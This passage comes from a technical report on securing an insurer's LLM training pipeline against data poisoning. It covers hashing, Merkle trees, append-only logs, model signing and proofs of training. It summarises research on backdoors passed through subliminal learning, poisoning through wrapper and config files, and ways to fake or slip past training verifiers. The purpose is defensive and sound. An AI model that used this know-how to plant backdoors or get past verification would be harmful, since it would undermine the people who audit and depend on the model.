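Step 5 takes the most work. A useful log entry includes the hashes of the data before and after the change, the exact version of the filtering code, its settings, the number of records in and out, and who ran it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) also lists the sampling policy, the rules for how training draws on the data. Without it, the insurer might know that a record was in the dataset but not how often it was used in training.

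Existing software can record part of a dataset's lineage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common combination of two open-source tools, DVC (Data Version Control) and MLflow. DVC stores large files under their own hashes, so a saved version of the code points to the exact bytes of every input. MLflow logs the settings and results of each training run.

Lineage records can be wrong even when no one has falsified them. In DVC, developers list the files each processing step depends on, and the tool reruns a step only if something on the list changes. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, replayed 38,083 saved changes from 714 public DVC projects to see how often the lists were incomplete. In 3.3% of the changes, DVC's rule would have reused an old result even though code or settings behind it had changed. At least one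 such change occurred in 31% of the projects. When they checked 40 of these cases by hand, they confirmed a missing dependency in 36.

A lineage log could therefore attribute a dataset to the current version of a filter when an older version produced it. Adding every file that a step's code imports, which a program can do automatically, cut the rate from 3.3% to 0.4%. Public projects may be sloppier than an insurer's, but I expect hand-written lists to have gaps anywhere.

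### What to do when a check fails

NSA recommends that the downloader discard any item that doesn't match its published hash. If the signed database fails its check when a training run opens it, NSA recommends that the organisation abort the training and audit the whole database for modifications.

A failed signature shows only that the data has changed since it was signed. The check fails in the same way whether a faulty disk corrupted one byte or someone rewrote 250 records. Training on the data would build any poison into the weights, so aborting is the safer choice, and the insurer can keep last week's release in service while staff investigate.

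Staff who have sat through several audits caused by harmless reformatting will be tempted to override the rule the next time, so it is worth removing the harmless causes of failure.

The insurer can check the dataset before training or during it. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), the training program verifies the dataset before loading any of it, which leaves a short gap in which someone could change the files. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) closes the gap by hashing records as they arrive in the memory of the graphics processor that does the training. But the combined hash for the dataset is complete only after the last batch, when earlier batches have already changed the model. If the check fails, the insurer has to discard the new weights. The insurer could do both checks, since hashing is fast. *Sentry* hashes datasets up to 180 times faster than its baseline on an ordinary processor.

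### Hash trees

A single hash of the whole dataset can't show which record changed. Signing each record would solve that, but the insurer would have 2,000,000 signatures to manage. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, needs only one signature and still lets the insurer check individual records.

Take four records, A, B, C and D. Let H be the hash function, and let ‖ mean joining two pieces of data end to end.

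- Hash each record: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D).
- Hash the results in pairs: ab = H(a ‖ b), cd = H(c ‖ d).
- Hash the pair of pairs: root = H(ab ‖ cd).

The insurer signs the root. If anyone changes C, then c, cd and the root all change too, and the signature no longer fits.

To prove that record C belongs to the signed dataset, the insurer hands over C and the hashes d and ab. The person checking computes c from C, combines it with d to get cd, combines that with ab to get a root, and compares this root with the signed one. They never see A, B or D, which matters if the records describe other customers' insurance claims.

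A common hash function, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes however large the record is. For the insurer's dataset:

2,000,000 × 32 bytes = 64 MB of record hashes

log₂(2,000,000) ≈ 20.9, so a proof needs about 21 hashes

21 × 32 bytes = 672 bytes per proof

The upper levels of the tree add roughly another 64 MB. Even for ten billion web documents, whose record hashes would fill 320 GB, a proof would need only 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes.

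A tree also speeds up the audit after a failed check, if the insurer kept the original tree somewhere safe. The auditor rehashes the data, compares the two halves of the old and new trees, and repeats the comparison within the half that differs. This locates a single altered record in about 21 steps.

*Poisoned Acoustics* describes a tree for labelled audio recordings whose bottom level hashes each recording's identifier and label together with the hashes of its files. If the hash covered only the audio, an attacker could switch a label without changing the tree. The insurer should also include the supplier's name and the arrival time in each record's hash, so that nobody can later reassign a bad record to a different supplier undetected.

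Sentry uses another construction, the lattice hash, for datasets that training shuffles and mixes. It adds up the hashes of the records, so for two sets with no members in common:

LtHash(S₁ ∪ S₂) = LtHash(S₁) + LtHash(S₂)

The order of the records doesn't affect the total. Sentry keeps a running total for each source and can check each supplier's signature even when every batch contains records from several suppliers. However, a lattice hash offers no short proof for a single record.

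### Append-only logs

A hash tree describes one version of a dataset. The insurer also needs a history of versions, and an ordinary log file won't do, because an administrator can edit it. In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change old ones without leaving evidence. One way to build it is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

Lₙ = H(entryₙ ‖ Lₙ₋₁)

If somebody rewrites the week 10 entry in week 16, its hash changes, and so does the hash of every entry after it.

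The chain alone doesn't stop someone who controls the entire log, because they can recompute all the later hashes and present a consistent forgery. The insurer can prevent this by regularly giving the latest hash to a party that person doesn't control, such as an outside auditor, whose copy would contradict a forged history. If the insurer does this every week, a forger could safely alter only the entries made since the last hash was shared. *Poisoned Acoustics* similarly suggests publishing the root of the hash tree, for example through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

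An employee might also change the data without logging it. The log can still reveal this if each entry contains the hashes of the data before and after the change it records, because the next entry's starting hash won't match the previous entry's final one.

### How much to record, and where to keep it

The insurer can track lineage by supplier, delivery (batch) or individual record. The table assumes that every supplier sends one delivery of equal size each week.

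| Lineage kept by | Entries per week | What the insurer can isolate if a week 10 delivery is bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | 40 | Everything that supplier ever sent |
| Delivery | 40 | That delivery, about 50,000 records |
| Record | 2,000,000 | Any chosen records from it, even after merging and editing |

Tracking individual records takes only 64 MB of storage a week. The harder part is making every script that splits, merges or rewrites records carry their identifiers through. Where an old script can't do that, tracking deliveries is a reasonable minimum, and it takes no more entries than tracking suppliers.

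The next choice is whether to keep copies of the data or only links to it. Links take almost no space, but the page behind a link can change or vanish, which makes split-view poisoning possible. A hash stored with the link reveals a change but can't restore the original. If the insurer's records average 2,000 bytes, copies of all of them would fill 4 GB, so it should keep copies. Storing copies would cost much more for a developer working with billions of images.

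The log can be an ordinary file, a signed append-only log or a distributed ledger, in which several organisations hold copies and must agree on each addition. *Attestream* (2026) describes a distributed ledger design in which the data provider registers a hash of each dataset it prepares. The provider and the customer both sign an entry for each delivery, and the customer alone registers each model it trains on the delivered data.

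The double signature would be useful to the insurer because its supplier could not deny having sent the delivery with the 250 poisoned records, and nobody could accuse the insurer of adding them. But the two companies could instead sign an ordinary delivery note and keep it in the insurer's append-only log. A ledger makes more sense when many organisations share data and none of them trusts another to keep the records.

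There is little evidence on how well these designs work over years of use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of controls on machine-learning systems and found that work on lineage was moving from editable logs to records linked by hashes, some anchored to a ledger. But few of the 44 studies showed long-term use in production.

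### Synthetic data and the model that wrote it

The source of a synthetic record is a model, usually with a prompt and sometimes with an older text to rewrite. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a reason for the insurer to record which model wrote the text even when the text looks harmless.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe a set-up in which a "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any reply containing anything but numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining replies sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. The training data never mentions cats, so no search of its content would find the problem.

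A backdoor can be transferred in the same way as a fondness for cats. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names, so it had only partly learned the backdoor. Its training also used the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text a supplier would normally deliver. Training on text alone also transferred the backdoor, but it took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

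The effect is much stronger when teacher and student share a base model. Later experiments also found it between different base models, although Banerjee and Aarne treat a shared base as a requirement. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two students learned from the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The student built on Llama, a different model family, named it in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

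Tang, Anand and Paulo saw the same pattern in smaller models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparable control, typically by 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different architectures, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and usually faded when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did produce it with full fine-tuning, in a 160-million-parameter model. Nobody has shown that an attacker could use it reliably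 against a company like the insurer. But recording the generating model takes little effort, and if that model later turns out to have a backdoor, the insurer will want to know which records it generated.

The insurer would face the greatest risk if a supplier generated records with a tampered version of the insurer's own base model. The model's family name wouldn't reveal the tampering, because a clean release and a backdoored fine-tune can share that name. The record should therefore include a hash of the generator's weights or, for a commercial service, the exact version and date. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), which audits a set of synthetic medical speech, also lists the prompt, the seed material, the temperature (which controls how random the output is), the code versions and whether the item passed a filter. Only the supplier knows most of this, so the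 insurer's contract would have to require the supplier to provide it.

### Where the records fall short

Hashes and signatures show only that data is unchanged, so they would not have exposed the supplier's 250 records. Similarly, NSA says that content credentials, which are signed notes on a media file's origin and edits, help establish where the file came from but don't show whether its content is true.

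A hash can also change when nothing important in the data has changed. Saving an image in another format, or a text file with different line endings, produces a new hash. Gan and Ghodsi avoid some of this by hashing the decoded data, such as an image's pixel values, instead of the stored file. For text, the insurer could convert every record to a standard form before hashing. However, the conversion may hide an attack. If it strips out invisible characters, for instance, the hash won't change when an attacker adds a trigger made of them. Keeping one hash of the raw file and another of the standard form avoids this problem and takes another 64 MB of storage.

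Deduplication and mixing can erase a record's source. Suppose two suppliers send the same poisoned text and the insurer keeps one copy, under the first supplier's name. If the insurer later removes everything from the second supplier, the poisoned text stays in the dataset. The log should therefore list every known source of a record. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* recommends the same for synthetic items that draw on several originals.

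Public datasets can have complicated lineages. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, found that 46.48% of one popular dataset, open-instruct-v1, was redundant because its makers had combined a dataset with a larger one that already contained it. Another, Caco-1.3M, had inherited 37.95% of the questions in a mathematics test from its upstream sources, although its makers had not included the test. Poisoned data could pass from one dataset to another in the same way.

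Permanent records also conflict with duties to delete. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, and insurance records contain a lot of personal data. NSA recommends an append-only database "where feasible" and acknowledges that organisations may need to delete old material, but doesn't explain how to reconcile the two.

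A common compromise is to keep the records outside the log and put only their hashes in it. The insurer can then delete a record, log the deletion and leave the hash tree intact. Someone can still recover a short piece of data from a bare hash, though. An eight-digit policy number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing prevents this, as long as the insurer deletes the random value along with the record. The insurer's lawyers would need to judge whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data. After the deletion, the insurer can no longer inspect the record or train on exactly the same data again.

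Even a complete record of text from the web may reveal little about its origin. A crawler can log the address and time of every page, but these identify the site, not the author. If an attacker posts poisoned text as a comment under a newspaper article, as in the method that Graf and colleagues studied, the lineage entry will show the newspaper as the source.

### How complete the documentation is in practice

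Most published measurements come from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They suggest that many organisations that build on public models and data start with almost no lineage.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on the platform in August 2025. They kept the models that at least one user had liked, and those models' ancestors. Only about 26% of these had a traceable training dataset, even counting datasets named by a model's ancestors. About 19% of the dataset names they found didn't lead to an identifiable dataset.

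Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a product's components, for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every bill had the required basic fields, but information that should come from a model's documentation, such as its datasets and limitations, was often sparse or missing. They measured whether the information was present, not whether it was correct. Even a correct dataset name can't be used to detect changes to individual records, as a hash of each record can.

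Datasets are not much better documented. *VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known medical image datasets on provenance, and they averaged 0.4 out of 5. The checklist is for a new standard the paper proposes, so older datasets were bound to score badly, but three of the four had no record of who made each annotation.

Researchers can rebuild some of the missing history. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), legal and AI experts traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. Li and colleagues used language models for much of the same kind of work. The models searched papers, blogs and project pages for the sources of 83 datasets and produced a map of 430 datasets with 971 links between them. Such maps show which datasets came from which, but they can't show where an individual record came from.

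The fields that software fills in are the most complete. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined the metadata of 554,300 Hugging Face datasets. Every dataset had a creation date, which the platform records automatically, but only 10.2% stated a language. The insurer should therefore have its import software record the time, sender and hashes automatically, and reject any delivery that lacks the details only the supplier can provide.

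## Linking a model to the data and code that produced it

Good lineage records would show that one supplier's delivery, including the 250 poisoned records, went into the insurer's week 10 dataset, but not which models were trained on that dataset. To trace those models, the insurer needs a record for each model that lists the exact data, code and earlier model used to produce it. The record for the week 16 release would list the week 15 release as its parent, the week 15 record would list the week 14 release, and so on back to the downloaded base model.

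### What a model's record must contain

Ideally, a record contains enough for someone else to set up the same training run again.

| Item | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Parent model | Hash of the exact weights at the start of training |
| Adapters and merges | Hash of every adapter and of every model merged in, with the proportions |
| Data | Signed root hash of each dataset version, and the order in which training used the records |
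| Code | Version of the training code, and hash of the software environment |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips, and driver version |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, number of steps and similar choices |
| Random seeds | The starting value for every random choice, such as shuffling |
| Tokenizer | Hash of the files that define how text becomes tokens |
| Chat template and wrapper | Hash of every file that shapes the model's input or output |
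| Serving copy | Hash of any compressed or converted version that customers use |

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, explain why some of the less obvious entries matter. An adapter, such as the small add-on that LoRA trains, belongs with one exact version of a model. Its behaviour on any other version is undefined, and no standard tool checks the match. Merging combines the weights of several models without further training, so a merged model can inherit a fault from any of them. The serving copy needs its own entry because developers often store its weights at lower precision to save memory, which can change some answers without changing the model's name.

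The software environment is too large to list by hand. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical stack of 48 open-source projects and found that it pulled in 11,508 packages. It is more practical to run training inside a container image, a packaged copy of the whole environment, and record the image's hash.

The insurer has to make the record during training because a lost record cannot be replaced. An engineer who loses the build log for ordinary software can often rebuild the program and get a new log, but repeating a training run gives different weights.

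### Why templates count as part of the model

A chat template is a text pattern that adds markers and standing instructions around a user's message before the model receives it. A wrapper is a program around the model that builds the prompt and may edit the answer. Developers usually distribute both as small text files alongside the weights, and a reviewer could easily dismiss them as formatting.

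Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, changed the behaviour of fifteen deployed models by altering only a wrapper and a configuration file, without touching the weights or training data. The change took effect when the two files worked together, so scanning each file separately could miss it. The planted behaviour was deliberately harmless, such as adding a banner to the answer. It appeared in 91% to 100% of cases in the five models used for the main test.

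Standard evaluations would probably not have caught it, since the models' accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on six benchmarks of classification, reasoning and questions about images.

Signing the weights alone did not stop the attack either. With the wrapper and configuration file unsigned, the planted behaviour still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases. The drop is odd because the signatures did not cover the altered files. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to how outputs were formatted and filtered. They conclude that signing the full bundle would block the attack, which follows from how signatures work, but they did not measure it. That protection also depends on the user insisting on the original developer's signature, because an attacker can sign a tampered bundle too.

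The insurer should therefore hash and sign its templates and wrapper together with the weights, and treat an edit to any of them as a new version of the model.

### Signatures, build attestations and bills of materials

OpenSSF Model Signing is a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. Version 1.0 handles models of any format or size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*).

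A developer can sign with an ordinary key pair or through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an existing account, such as a company email login. With Sigstore, the developer doesn't have to guard a private key for years. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the service also records each signature in a public log, where the developer could spot any that nobody at the company made. The person checking a signature has to supply the identity they expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require, because otherwise a stranger's valid signature would pass.

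A build attestation is a signed statement from the system that built a file, listing the inputs and the procedure. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines increasing levels of assurance for such statements, and a related framework, in-toto, signs each step of a pipeline separately. Both come from ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that they fit models poorly, because the frameworks assume that each product has one parent and that repeating a step gives the same result.

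A bill of materials for AI lists a model's datasets, parent model and software, so an organisation can search for every model whose bill lists a compromised dataset. The search depends on complete and accurate entries, but Erfan and colleagues often found them sparse.

| Tool | What it proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model signature | The holder of this identity approved exactly these files | How the model was made, and whether it is safe |
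| Build attestation | This build system declared these inputs and this procedure | Whether the build system was honest or compromised |
| Bill of materials | Nothing by itself; with a signature, who made the claims | Whether the list is correct and complete |

The weakness in the second row matters in practice. Early in 2026, attackers compromised the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting programs to language models, and published a release that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the case to show that a compromised pipeline can attach valid signatures to malicious output. In their view, SLSA and in-toto only move the trust from the model to whoever signs the attestation.

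One suggestion is to rely on attestations for as few steps as possible. Filtering data, converting formats and compressing weights usually give the same output every time, so a second team can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Only the training step then has to rely on an attestation.

Some model hubs have adopted signing. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC Catalog, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the standard. Cesarano and Monperrus report that a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues of Hugging Face, the largest hub, found provenance details widely incomplete and rarely signed. That study predates the signing standard, so this may have improved.

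### Why a second training run gives different weights

Signatures and attestations rely on someone's statement about how the model was trained. Retraining the model from the same record and comparing the results is the obvious way to check that statement, but the weights won't match exactly even if everyone was honest.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. In standard arithmetic on an ordinary computer:

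(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A graphics processor splits each large sum among thousands of units, and the order in which it adds their results can vary with the chip, the driver and the timing of the run. Changing the order can change how the total is rounded. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so these tiny differences grow over thousands of steps. Two untampered runs with the same data and code can therefore end with different weights and different hashes.

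Engineers can force a fixed order of operations, but this slows training. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *OVIG* that a system that reproduces every bit added 4.75 times as much computation as their own checking system. Most proofs of training instead accept small differences, and an attacker can try to hide tampering within the margin they allow.

### Proofs from saved checkpoints

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes a way to settle disputes over who trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints during training and logs which data was used between them. A verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts the claim if the results are close enough. The scheme is meant to make faking a log take at least as much work as training honestly.

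*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) introduces ways to fake a proof-of-learning training log with a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed, and they work across different verifier settings. It concludes that nobody can build a provably secure version of proof-of-learning without a better theory of how deep learning finds its solutions.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) go further and ask for proof that the model learned only from the declared data. The trainer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier then makes four checks.

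The first check is on the random seed, which must come from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the training records, r is a short number the trainer picks, and H and ‖ mean hashing and joining, as in the hash tree. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the records. If the trainer later swaps even one record in the declared dataset, the whole order changes and no longer matches the checkpoints.

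The second check uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a record d and a checkpoint W:

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

A high value of M means the model predicts d better than text it has never seen. If the trainer declared the data honestly, M is usually highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on d. If the trainer invented a checkpoint or skipped some of the data, the peak is missing or weaker.

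In the third check, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looks for unusual jumps. In the fourth, the verifier reruns training for any suspicious interval, as in proof-of-learning.

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. When they sampled 1% of the records, the new tests used about 1.3% as much compute as the training, not counting any retraining. The tests detected logs spliced together from two training runs and logs with invented checkpoints, and they gave a warning when the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of an interval's data.

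Secretly added data is harder to catch, because the verifier can't test whether the model has memorized records that the verifier has never seen. When Choi and colleagues added 5% extra data from another source to one interval, only the jump in the weights and the retraining revealed it. They say that a modest addition within a few intervals would escape detection, and that the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

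A later experiment supports that warning. Su and colleagues simulated a trainer who nudges each update towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as the verifier's test allows. Under the memory test, the nudges changed 86% of the targeted answers, the same as with no verifier. This was a harsh test of only part of the protocol, since they left out the retraining and targeted the answers the model was least sure of. Their account of proof-of-learning is inconsistent, because the text reports successful attacks but the results for single-step intervals show a success rate of zero.

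The verifier also needs similar hardware and access to the trainer's data and code. Companies may refuse to give that access, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes repeating parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust.

### What the checkpoints cost

To resume training from a checkpoint exactly, the insurer needs more than the weights. A common set-up stores each parameter as a 2-byte working copy, a 4-byte precise copy and two 4-byte running averages that the optimizer uses to size its updates. That makes 14 bytes per parameter. For the insurer's model:

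8,000,000,000 × 14 bytes = 112 GB for one full training state

If the insurer trains on 200 records at a time, one pass through its 2,000,000 records takes 10,000 steps.

| Full states saved | Number | Storage per release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every step | 10,000 | 1.12 PB |
| Every 500th step | 20 | 2.24 TB |
| Every 2,000th step | 5 | 560 GB |

Saving every step is not feasible for a weekly release, but 2.24 TB per release fits on one ordinary disk. The seven affected releases would need about 16 TB in total. The insurer could save only the working copy of the weights, which takes 16 GB each time, but training resumed from it would differ slightly from the original run.

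Wider spacing between saved states means each check requires more computation. With a state saved every 500 steps, the verifier has to repeat 500 steps, or 5% of the run, to check one interval. If someone tampered with only one of the 20 intervals, checking one interval at random would detect the tampering 5% of the time.

Long intervals also give rounding differences more time to grow, so the verifier usually has to allow a wider margin. Su and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing gradients, the directions in which each weight should move, instead of the weights. They first run honest training on several types of chip to see how much the gradients normally differ. The trainer then commits to its checkpoints before learning which intervals the verifiers will repeat.

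With a state saved every 2,000 steps, the system cut storage by a factor of 1,996 compared with saving every step, and added 14.3% to the computation. None of the attacks tested succeeded, including the nudges that had got past the memory test. However, in the calibration runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, training changed only about 25 million parameters, or about 1 billion in one case. The system also doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's running averages, and it depends on most of the verifiers being honest.

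### Checking while training runs

*PoTS* (Proof-of-Training-Steps; Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) checks individual training steps as they happen, so tampering can be found before the company has paid for the whole run. The trainer reports the batch of data, the settings and the new weights. The auditor starts from the previous weights, repeats the step for only the last layer or last few layers, and measures how far the result is from the trainer's. If the difference is larger than honest repeats of the step would produce, the trainer did something undeclared.

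Repeating only the last layers loses little over a single step, because their update depends on the weights at the start of the step, which the trainer and auditor share. If the auditor waits several steps before comparing, the comparison gets worse because the trainer's early layers have changed and the auditor's have not.

Checking a training step took as little as a third of the time needed to run it. Seddik and colleagues tested the method on four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In their tests, the trainer declared a clean batch but used a partly poisoned one. For three of the models, checking only the last layer was enough to detect this once about 10% of the batch was poisoned. For the fourth, 50% of the batch had to be poisoned, though checking a few more layers helped.

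The insurer's case is much harder because its 250 poisoned records, scattered across 10,000 steps, would usually appear one at a time in batches of 200. One record is 0.5% of a batch, a twentieth of the smallest share in the experiments. The method also needs identical hardware on both sides, and it is poorly suited to LoRA adapters because LoRA usually leaves the last layer unchanged.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) put the checking program on the trainer's own machines. At every step, it records fingerprints of the data, the weights and the optimizer's state in a signed, append-only log. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps during training. An outsider can later check the log without repeating the training. In the main tests, which split the work across processors, the system lengthened training by at most 19% for language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters.

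The chance of catching undeclared data depends mainly on how many steps it touches. If the program repeats each step with probability 1%, the chance of catching at least one of k dishonest steps is

1 − 0.99^k

An employee who added 250 undeclared records across 250 different training steps would face a 92% chance of discovery. Putting them all in two steps would cut that chance to 2%, but it might also make the attack fail. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned samples when the samples were concentrated in the same batches.

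The main weakness is the checking program. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't imitate or alter the program. This is a strong assumption, because the trainer controls the computer it runs on. Their formal proof relies on a slower cryptographic method instead.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for that assumption by letting a trainer prove mathematically that certain weights came from a committed dataset and procedure, without revealing either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes them as still at the prototype stage. Liu and Sharma cite one system that takes just under a second to prove each training step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving the insurer's 10,000 steps would take about three months, but the insurer releases a new model every week.

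Even a perfect proof of training would not have exposed the supplier's poison any more than hashes and signatures did, because the insurer declared the delivery honestly. These methods are meant to catch an employee who trains on extra data or an outside company that doesn't follow the agreed procedure. Liu and Sharma's log can also show that training did not use a particular record. After the discovery, the insurer could use it to confirm that the week 9 release was not trained on any of the 250 records.

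### A downloaded model with no training records

The insurer did not train its base model and, like most buyers, received little beyond the model files. A buyer can still ask the supplier for more and check some of what it sends.

| Question | Ask for | Verify | Only assume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are these the developer's files? | A signature on the whole bundle, templates included | The signature and the signer's identity | That nobody had taken over the signer's account |
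| What is the model's parent? | The parent's name and hash | Whether the two sets of weights look related | That there were no other parents |
| What data did it learn from? | A list of datasets with hashes, the data order and some checkpoints | Selected intervals, by repeating them | That the list is complete |
| Does it have a backdoor? | The developer's test results | The buyer's own tests, within their limits | That the tests missed nothing |

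The first row is the easiest to check, and it is worth checking before anyone opens the files. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A buyer can avoid most of this risk by accepting only file formats that store numbers and no code.

Outsiders can sometimes check a model's parent without the developer's help, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of the weights close to their original values. Researchers are using this kind of evidence to build tests of whether one model was derived from another, as in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026). Such a test might expose a false claim about the parent, but it can't reveal what data the developer added.

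Tracing a model to its training data depends almost entirely on what the developer discloses. The research group EleutherAI published checkpoints and the exact data order for its Pythia models, so anyone with suitable hardware can repeat part of the training. Few commercial developers are likely to disclose as much. A buyer with some bargaining power could ask for less, such as a signed list of datasets and a contractual promise to report any poisoning the developer discovers later.

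If the developer offers nothing, the insurer's own record has to begin with the download. The insurer should log and hash the files as it would a supplier's delivery, and keep a complete copy, since the developer may replace or withdraw the original. It can then prove that its week 1 release started from exactly those files. It should also record that it is only assuming the files were clean when they arrived.

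## Controlling changes to data, training code and weights

The insurer's lineage records show what went into each model, but it takes change control to stop someone from putting the wrong thing in. Most of its rules come from ordinary software development, where a programmer proposes a change, a colleague reviews it, and a program merges it into the shared version. These rules fit training data less well because a reviewer can't read 50,000 records as closely as 50 lines of code.

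### A new supplier's first delivery

Suppose the insurer wants to add a 41st supplier, whose first delivery contains 50,000 records.

| Step | What happens | Evidence it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | A data engineer asks to add the delivery and becomes its owner | Dated request with the owner's name, the purpose and the delivery's hash |
| Risk class | Written rules put any new supplier in the high-risk class | The class and the rule behind it |
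| Review | A reviewer runs the filters, reads a random sample and checks where the supplier got the records | List of the records read, filter results and comments |
| Approval | Someone other than the owner accepts the delivery | Signed approval naming the exact hash |
| Signed merge | A program checks the approval and the hash, adds the records and signs the new dataset version | New signed root hash, linked to the approval |
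| Staged release | The insurer trains and tests a candidate model, then gives it a small share of requests before the rest | Test results, the model's hash and the name of whoever approved each increase |
| Log | The program records each step as it happens | A chain of append-only entries from request to release |

Several rules in *Source*, the part of the SLSA framework that covers source code, transfer well to data. At the highest level, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, which is a version that others build on. They must approve the final revision, so any edit made during review needs its own review. Each approval also applies to only one context. If the new supplier resends its file with 300 extra records, the insurer needs a new approval, and approval for a test dataset doesn't cover the production one.

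SLSA also requires that reviewers get a clear view of what a change will do. Code reviewers see the changed lines, and for a large data delivery a random sample is a reasonable substitute. If 250 of 50,000 records are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them, compared with about 12% for a sample of the same size from the full dataset. Reviewing deliveries as they arrive is therefore much more effective than auditing the merged dataset.

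At ten seconds a record, reading 1,000 records from each of the 40 regular deliveries would take 111 hours a week. Reading 200 from each would take 22 hours, and a sample of that size from a delivery like the poisoned one would have a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned record. Reviewing only new suppliers would have missed the insurer's 250 poisoned records, which came from an existing supplier in a delivery that such a rule would treat as routine. A compromise is to read a small sample from every delivery, and a large one whenever the size, format or sending account has changed.

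### Assets that teams leave out

A company may guard its datasets and weights but let anyone on the team edit the files that shape them. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit software-security group, recommends version control and restricted access for system prompts, reward functions, feedback datasets and the configuration of AI agents. It also recommends extending the protections for training data to any documents a model retrieves while answering. Filters, labelling instructions and evaluation sets need the same protection.

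| Asset | Purpose | What a malicious edit could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data filter | Decides which records enter training | Let poisoned records through |
| Labelling instructions | Tell people how to mark examples | Make honest labellers produce wrong labels |
| Reward model | Scores a model's answers during training | Reward the behaviour the attacker wants |
| Evaluation set | Tests each release | Remove the questions that would expose a fault |
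| System prompt | Gives the live model standing instructions | Change its behaviour at once, without training |
| Retrieval index | Holds documents the live model can look up | Feed it false information |

Labelling instructions are easy to overlook because they are ordinary documents. If someone added a sentence telling labellers to mark all claims from one repair company as genuine, the labellers could produce thousands of bad labels in good faith. The records would accurately show who made each label, but they would not identify the attacker.

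The insurer should also stop the people who train a model from editing its evaluation set, because an employee who controls both can plant a fault and delete the test for it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. The attacker would then not need to get the trigger into each user's message.

### How a weakened filter lets poison in

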